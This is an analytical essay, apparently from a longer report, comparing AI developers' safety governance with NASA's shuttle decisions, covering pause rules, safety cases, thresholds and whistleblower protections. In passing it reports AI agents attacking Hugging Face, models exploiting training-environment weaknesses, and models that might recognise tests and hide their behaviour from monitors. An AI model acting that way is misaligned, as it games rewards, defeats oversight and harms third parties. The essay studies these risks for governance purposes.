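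In August, OpenAI announced a rule that is the most direct answer to the Challenger decision. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that staff must pause a training run or evaluation if they cannot show within 30 minutes that an alert is a false alarm. In June, the people on call had let the evaluation continue. The new rule puts the burden of proof on those who want to continue. It could still weaken if frequent alerts led staff to call them false out of habit.

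OpenAI also disclosed six more incidents in September and introduced a process for reporting safety problems internally, according to *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026). Anthropic temporarily paused some of its training too (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI's reports on its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face*).

Barkett and colleagues suggest a test for whether a company is learning or drifting. Changes to its safety policy should follow new information about safety if it is learning, but follow competitors' moves and make the wording more permissive if it is drifting. OpenAI's current changes pass the first part of this test. OpenAI's 2025 *Preparedness Framework* required safeguards during development, not just before release, for any model that reached a "Critical" level of capability. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold*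 (2026) reports that OpenAI began rewriting its rules after the attack and halted its largest planned training run of one kind.

However, timing alone cannot settle the matter. A company can also rewrite a limit because its models have reached it and it has become inconvenient. To tell the difference, someone would have to compare the old and new rules clause by clause.

### Where the comparison with NASA weakens

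Engineers designed the booster joint, so they could say what it was supposed to do and measure how far an O-ring had burned. A model's behaviour comes out of training and isn't designed in the same way. Barkett and colleagues admit that it is often unclear whether odd behaviour is an anomaly or how the system normally works.

Even after the Hugging Face attack, people did not agree on what had gone wrong. AI safety researchers largely saw an alignment failure, meaning the models did not pursue the goals people intended. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, look for a middle position between this view and that of cybersecurity experts. How a problem is labelled affects which standard applies to it, as it did when two NASA offices closed the same foam problem with conflicting conclusions.

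The AI companies' standards are also new. NASA wrote its rule against debris before the shuttle flew and kept it for more than 20 years while foam kept falling off the tank. Anthropic first published its scaling policy in September 2023. A company that changes such a new rule may be lowering its standards, or it may have discovered that the rule measured the wrong thing.

A company can also withdraw many of its models, whereas NASA could not recall a shuttle once the boosters had lit. OpenAI cut off access to its long-running model and quarantined the one mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack. The ability to withdraw a model makes it more reasonable to release one with some uncertainty and watch what happens. But withdrawal works only if someone notices the problem in time and the company still controls the model, which it no longer does once people have downloaded the weights, the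 numbers that make the model work.

A clean record can also be stronger evidence of safety for AI than for the shuttle, because people use the models so often. Suppose every use carries the same chance of disaster. After n uses without a disaster, we can be 95 percent confident that the chance is below about 3/n. The 24 shuttle flights before Challenger could rule out only a risk above roughly 12 percent per flight, while a million harmless uses of a model would lower that limit to about three in a million per use. But this assumes that the next million uses will be like the last, with the same model and nobody trying harder to misuse it.

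### Where the danger of drift may be greater

That assumption fails whenever a company releases a new model, which may have abilities its predecessor lacked and may fail in ways nobody has tested for, as OpenAI's long-running model did. Before STS-113, a NASA manager could at least argue, though wrongly, that the foam ramp's design had not changed, but nobody could argue that about a new AI model.

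Old tests can also become too easy for new models. Opus 4.6 scored close to 100 percent on one of Anthropic's cybersecurity benchmarks, and the company wrote that its current benchmarks could no longer track progress in this area. A good safety record with earlier models is then weak evidence that the new one is safe, and the tests that might have provided better evidence no longer can. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's releases are a month or two apart, which leaves little time to understand one model before the next replaces it.

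Training can also make a tolerated fault worse, whereas surviving one leak did not make an O-ring more likely to leak on the next flight. According to Axios, OpenAI found that some of its models had been rewarded in training after exploiting weaknesses in their environment, which can teach a model to do it again. During one training run, agents increasingly looked for such weaknesses when their proper tools were missing or broken. A company that tolerates this behaviour because it has done no harm may be strengthening it as well as getting used to it.

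Barkett and colleagues conclude that each new generation of models needs its own evidence of safety, whatever happened with the last one. OpenAI took a similar position in September 2026, when it wrote that companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Ideally, this documentation would be a safety case, a structured argument from evidence that a system is safe enough for a stated use. But in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI describes such cases as an aspiration and admits it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings complexity nobody has dealt with before.

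## What authority and protection do safety staff at AI companies have?

In its *Recommendations*, the Columbia Accident Investigation Board proposed taking control of the shuttle's technical rules away from the managers responsible for flying on time. At Anthropic and OpenAI, the executives who run the company also have the main say over whether a model is safe enough to release. Their boards can intervene, and safety staff now have legal protection that Thiokol's engineers lacked. But neither company has published a rule that requires delaying a release when a safety researcher objects.

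### Who makes the decisions

Under the latest version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, a staff member called the Responsible Scaling Officer carries out the policy and approves decisions to develop or release models. Anthropic also created the Long-Term Benefit Trust to help hold the company to its public mission.

Under OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework, a Safety Advisory Group of company leaders recommends safeguards, top executives accept or reject the recommendations, and a board committee oversees those decisions. A second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, explains how OpenAI meets its legal duties in California and the European Union.

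The table applies the Columbia board's main questions to both companies.

| Question | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who writes the thresholds? | The CEO and the officer propose changes; the board approves them after consulting the Trust | The company develops them and the advisory group approves them |
| Who may waive them? | Not stated; the officer interprets the policy | Not stated; executives can reject the group's advice on safeguards |
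| Who decides what counts as an anomaly? | Not stated; the officer receives reports of possible breaches of the policy | Staff following an internal incident plan; who has the last word is not stated |
| Who verifies that a model is ready? | Staff assess the risk; the CEO and the officer decide whether the assessment is adequate | The group advises, executives decide, and the board committee can halt a release |
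| Who pays for the checking? | The officer oversees resources; a separate budget is not stated | Not stated |
| Who hears an appeal? | The officer, another executive or a director, but only about breaches of the policy | Not stated; staff can report a possible safety incident |

For OpenAI, "not stated" refers to the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which directs readers to the 2025 document for more about release decisions.

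Anthropic's CEO is in much the same position as NASA's Administrator in 2006, who heard the objections to launching STS-121 and was also responsible for the schedule. The Responsible Scaling Officer could be an important check, because the officer and the CEO make the final decision together. But Anthropic does not state what happens if they disagree, or who can dismiss the officer. The officer has more power than NASA's chief engineer had in 2006 if they can block a decision, but is only an adviser if the CEO can overrule or replace them.

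Anthropic's board and the Trust usually learn of the decision afterwards. They have to approve it only if the company relies heavily on "marginal risk", the argument that its models add little danger because other companies' models are already dangerous. This exception is well chosen because executives under commercial pressure could use that argument to justify almost any release.

Staff comments on a risk report also go to the CEO and the officer before they decide, and then to the board and the Trust. A dissenting researcher could reach the top of the company in writing, whereas Boisjoly never reached the top of NASA that way. However, Anthropic publishes these reports every three to six months, not with each release. It promises a separate analysis for a new model only if the model is significantly more capable than those already analysed.

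OpenAI's board committee has used its power. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign about the company's structure, quotes trial testimony from the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, that the committee had twice "formally requested a delay of models". Kolter added that it had asked for more information before its final review on many other occasions. This is good evidence that people outside OpenAI's management can slow a release, but the quoted testimony does not show what would have happened if the executives had refused.

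NASA's waiver process at least required a programme to ask permission before it flew, and neither company describes anything like it. Anthropic promises either to keep to the safeguards in its risk reports or to "track and report noteworthy changes and deviations", usually in a later report. Outsiders therefore learn what happened, but nobody independent has to approve the change or deviation beforehand.

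A company that writes its own thresholds may not need waivers, because it can change the thresholds instead. Anthropic revised at least one threshold in three of its four policy updates between April and July 2026. In July it specified that the threshold for automated AI research would not count as crossed if AI tools were greatly speeding up research but other factors were slowing it down, so that overall progress stayed steady. This is sensible, because the threshold is supposed to detect runaway acceleration. But crossing it can also make outside review of a risk report compulsory, so a narrow definition can postpone that review.

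Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI began rewriting its 2025 framework after its Astra model came close to the "Critical" threshold for hacking. Under the existing rules, reaching that threshold would have halted Astra's development until OpenAI specified good enough safeguards. According to eWeek, OpenAI considered the original framework, written mostly in 2023, obsolete for models that can hack on their own. OpenAI may well be right, but under the Columbia board's plan, someone with no stake in Astra would have made that judgment.

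Safety teams also need money for computing power and salaries. Constantin reported that OpenAI's new monitoring adds a computing overhead of about 20 percent. Executives who want to train the next model faster will always have a reason to cut overhead that large, and neither company describes a budget that would protect it.

Google DeepMind sets out its rules in its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which it updated in April. Google (2026) states that an internal Launch Review forum approves the release of models. A commentary, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, calls the new governance section thin and finds that the framework still relies on internal judgement, with limited accountability to outsiders.

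### How a safety case shifts the burden of proof

Before both shuttle accidents, managers in effect asked engineers to prove that the danger was real. A safety case is supposed to prevent this. The people who want to release a model start with a claim, for example that it will not help a novice make a biological weapon. They break the claim into smaller ones and give evidence for each, and someone else judges the argument. If the evidence is missing or unclear, the company delays the release, even if nobody has shown that the model is dangerous.

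Google DeepMind (2025) requires a "corporate governance body" to approve the safety case for models with certain dangerous abilities before general release. Later that year the company extended the reviews to large internal rollouts, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). OpenAI now requires one review before a model moves from research to use by staff and another before release, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk*.

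In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI writes that it has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence. It also promises to record why it considers a model's risks acceptable and what foreseeable conditions might invalidate that reasoning.

A similar list of conditions could have changed the argument over Challenger. Thiokol's case for flying with damaged seals rested on past flights, none of which had been colder than 53°F. If the company had listed that as the minimum temperature, the forecast for 28 January would have invalidated the case. The managers would have needed a new argument for launching, regardless of what Boisjoly could prove. But somebody has to think of the condition first, and Thiokol had set no temperature limit even after the cold flight of January 1985.

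Safety cases can also fail because of who judges them. A reviewer who has to find a definite mistake before stopping a release is in the same position as Boisjoly. Anthropic acknowledges that companies may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment, and thinks third parties should ultimately decide which arguments are adequate, but for now its own CEO and Responsible Scaling Officer decide.

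The evidence can also be weaker than it looks. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, claims that severe hidden misalignment throughout a model is very unlikely, based partly on the company's experience with earlier models. This resembles NASA's argument from safe flights, although Anthropic also cites its training process and tests, and notes that models' abilities or tendencies could change suddenly as they grow.

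Safeguards may also share a weakness, as the booster's two O-rings did when joint rotation impaired both. If three safeguards each have a 10 percent chance of failing and the failures are unrelated, the chance that all three fail is 0.1 percent, but if a single hidden fault would defeat all of them, it could be as high as 10 percent. A model that can recognise tests and conceal what it is doing might defeat both the tests and the monitoring.

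A safety case also does little to restrain a company that can go ahead without a convincing one. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic originally committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time. It dropped that commitment in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive explaining that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

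The current policy still sets out the strong safety arguments that Anthropic thinks every developer should make, but the company does not promise to meet that standard unconditionally. It promises to delay its most capable models if it clearly has the lead and cannot make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It also promises to match its competitors' safeguards if all of them can make such an argument. Neither promise applies if Anthropic has no clear lead and at least one competitor cannot make that argument.

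Anthropic can still choose to be cautious. On 30 November it paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Most safety rules would have required less. But the CEO announced the pause in an essay, and a safety researcher who wants the next one will probably have to persuade the CEO too.

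### Routes around management

Thiokol's engineers had nobody to turn to after their managers overruled them. Anthropic's staff can report a possible breach of its scaling policy anonymously, either to the officer or to an executive who does not work under the officer. Complaints about the officer can go to a board member. The company promises to investigate promptly, protect the person who made the report from retaliation and update the board on all reports every quarter. In March 2026 it published a policy that added more reporting channels and a way to ask informally whether something might be a breach, according to Anthropic (2026).

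Anthropic also promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop current or former staff from publicly raising safety concerns. At least 200 employees see each risk report in full, so the executives could not easily hide its contents from everyone who might object.

The reporting channel covers only breaches of the policy. A researcher who thinks the evidence for a model's safety is poor may have no breach to report, because the policy lets the CEO and the officer decide that the evidence is good enough. NASA's formal dissent process is better in this respect because an engineer can appeal against a technical judgement even if everyone has followed the rules.

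California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects employees of frontier developers who report concerns, if their job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, or people inside the company with the power to act. They need reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the law, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public through a catastrophic risk. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

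SB 53 also shifts the burden of proof to the company once an employee shows that reporting contributed to their punishment. The company then has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have punished them anyway. This would have been difficult for Thiokol, given what its chairman told Congress about why the company had moved McDonald.

SB 53 protects a person who reports a danger, but it does not stop a model's release. The attorney general can seek fines but has no power under the law to hold the model back. The protection covers only employees, so an outside tester who finds the same problem cannot rely on it.

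Incident reporting happens only after something has gone wrong. California allows 15 days for most reports. From January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). A first violation can cost a developer up to $1 million, which is less than 0.2 percent of its annual revenue.

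These laws let the company decide first what to report. OpenAI lists employee escalation as one way it learns of possible incidents, which it then checks internally against the legal criteria. This gives the company much the same power over anomalies that the Columbia board wanted to take from the shuttle programme. A whistleblower can challenge the company's decision only after finding out about it.

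Illinois will go further by requiring annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). An auditor might notice that a company keeps overruling its safety staff, which no single incident report would reveal. How useful the audits are will depend on what the auditors examine. NASA's outside safety panel, for example, apparently never examined the booster joint. Anthropic already plans a roughly annual outside review, but only of whether it followed its procedures, not whether its decisions were right.

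Audits are also too infrequent to help with a particular release. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's CEO, Amodei (2026), supports a quicker check, in which outside evaluators work inside AI companies with access similar to an employee's. He writes that Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators, and he wants legislation to include them. They could hear about an objection the day someone makes it. That would help with the problem at Marshall, where managers kept the dispute to themselves, but access alone would not let an evaluator stop a release.

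### The night before a release

A safety researcher at a company with Anthropic's rules might discover at 6 p.m., with a release planned for the next morning, that a filter meant to block help with biological weapons works in English but fails in several other languages.

The researcher tells her manager and the Responsible Scaling Officer, one of the two people who make the final decision. Thiokol's engineers also got a same-day hearing, on the evening of 27 January 1986, but Boisjoly's objection would have had to pass through Kilminster, Mulloy, Reinartz and Aldrich to reach Jesse Moore at NASA headquarters. The researcher's more direct route is an improvement.

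What happens next depends on what the officer asks. If the officer asks whether the company can still show that the filter works, the release should wait, because Anthropic's standard for this danger requires a strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe, and the researcher has just found a flaw in that argument. If the officer asks her to show that someone will build a weapon, she can't, just as Boisjoly could not show that the seals would fail.

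The executives might then discuss it without the researcher. They could reason that monitoring will catch anyone who gets past the filter, and that the previous model probably had the same gap and nothing happened. Thiokol's managers argued similarly during their caucus. The executives may be partly right, but the policy does not require them to ask her whether the monitoring works in those languages, or to poll anyone else who tested the filter.

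If they decide to go ahead, she can contact several people but cannot make the company wait. She could report a suspected breach of the policy. The board will hear promptly if the company confirms a breach and finds that it involves a serious safety risk; otherwise, it will hear in the next quarterly update. The Trust can ask for an outside review of a risk report, but the company gives reviewers about 30 days to comment. At OpenAI, the board committee could delay the release if someone told it in time.

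She could also write to California's attorney general that night, and SB 53 would probably protect her, since a biological weapon could easily kill more than 50 people. McDonald had no such protection when he argued with Mulloy and Reinartz. But the attorney general's office is unlikely to act before morning, and the law would not protect her for telling a journalist.

The model is on sale by breakfast. Unlike NASA, the company can still fix the filter or withdraw the model, and she can keep arguing for either. It will be too late only if someone has already found and used the gap.

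A short automatic hold would help a safety researcher at the point where she has the least power. A written objection with a specific technical reason could stop a release for 48 hours, and only the board could end the hold early. She would not need to prove that the model was dangerous, and executives would still make the final decision. Using the hold before each of 12 releases in a year would add 24 days of delay in total. A 48-hour hold on the Challenger launch in 1986 would have lasted until about the time when warmer mornings were expected at Kennedy Space Center.

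### How AI companies differ from NASA and Thiokol

The comparison with Thiokol probably overstates the customer pressure on AI companies' safety staff, but it also overstates the outside checks on those companies. Thiokol had one dominant customer, NASA, which objected strongly to its advice. Safety staff at AI companies are less likely to face that kind of pressure, because no government agency commissions the companies' general releases. But NASA was also a check on Thiokol, because of Hardy's promise. An AI company can overrule its safety staff without anyone else's agreement.

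AI companies also have rivals close behind them. NASA could have waited two days for warmer weather without a less careful agency launching Challenger instead. Anthropic argues that if careful developers stop, those with the weakest protections will set the pace and the world could be less safe. This is a serious argument against one company stopping alone for a year, but a poor one against a two-day delay, which would hardly affect who is ahead. The decision is harder when nobody knows whether a repair will take a weekend or six months.

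The engineers whom Thiokol's managers overruled were the company's own seal experts, whereas safety staff at AI companies often did not build the model they are testing. They may know less about it than the team that trained it, and the two groups may honestly disagree. Executives then have a better excuse for siding with the builders. But being separate from the builders can also help testers, as it helped the independent group that tested the shuttle's software. The builders' advantage in knowledge is also smaller than an engineer's would be, because they did not design the model's behaviour piece by piece.

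The person who makes the final decision at an AI company may also own part of it. NASA's managers had budgets and careers to protect, but they had no ownership stake in the shuttle program. A founder who runs an AI company could gain or lose a fortune depending on how its releases go, and safety staff with shares have the same conflict on a smaller scale. Anthropic requires that its outside reviewers have no financial interest in the company, but it sets no such condition for the CEO or the officer who approve its risk reports.
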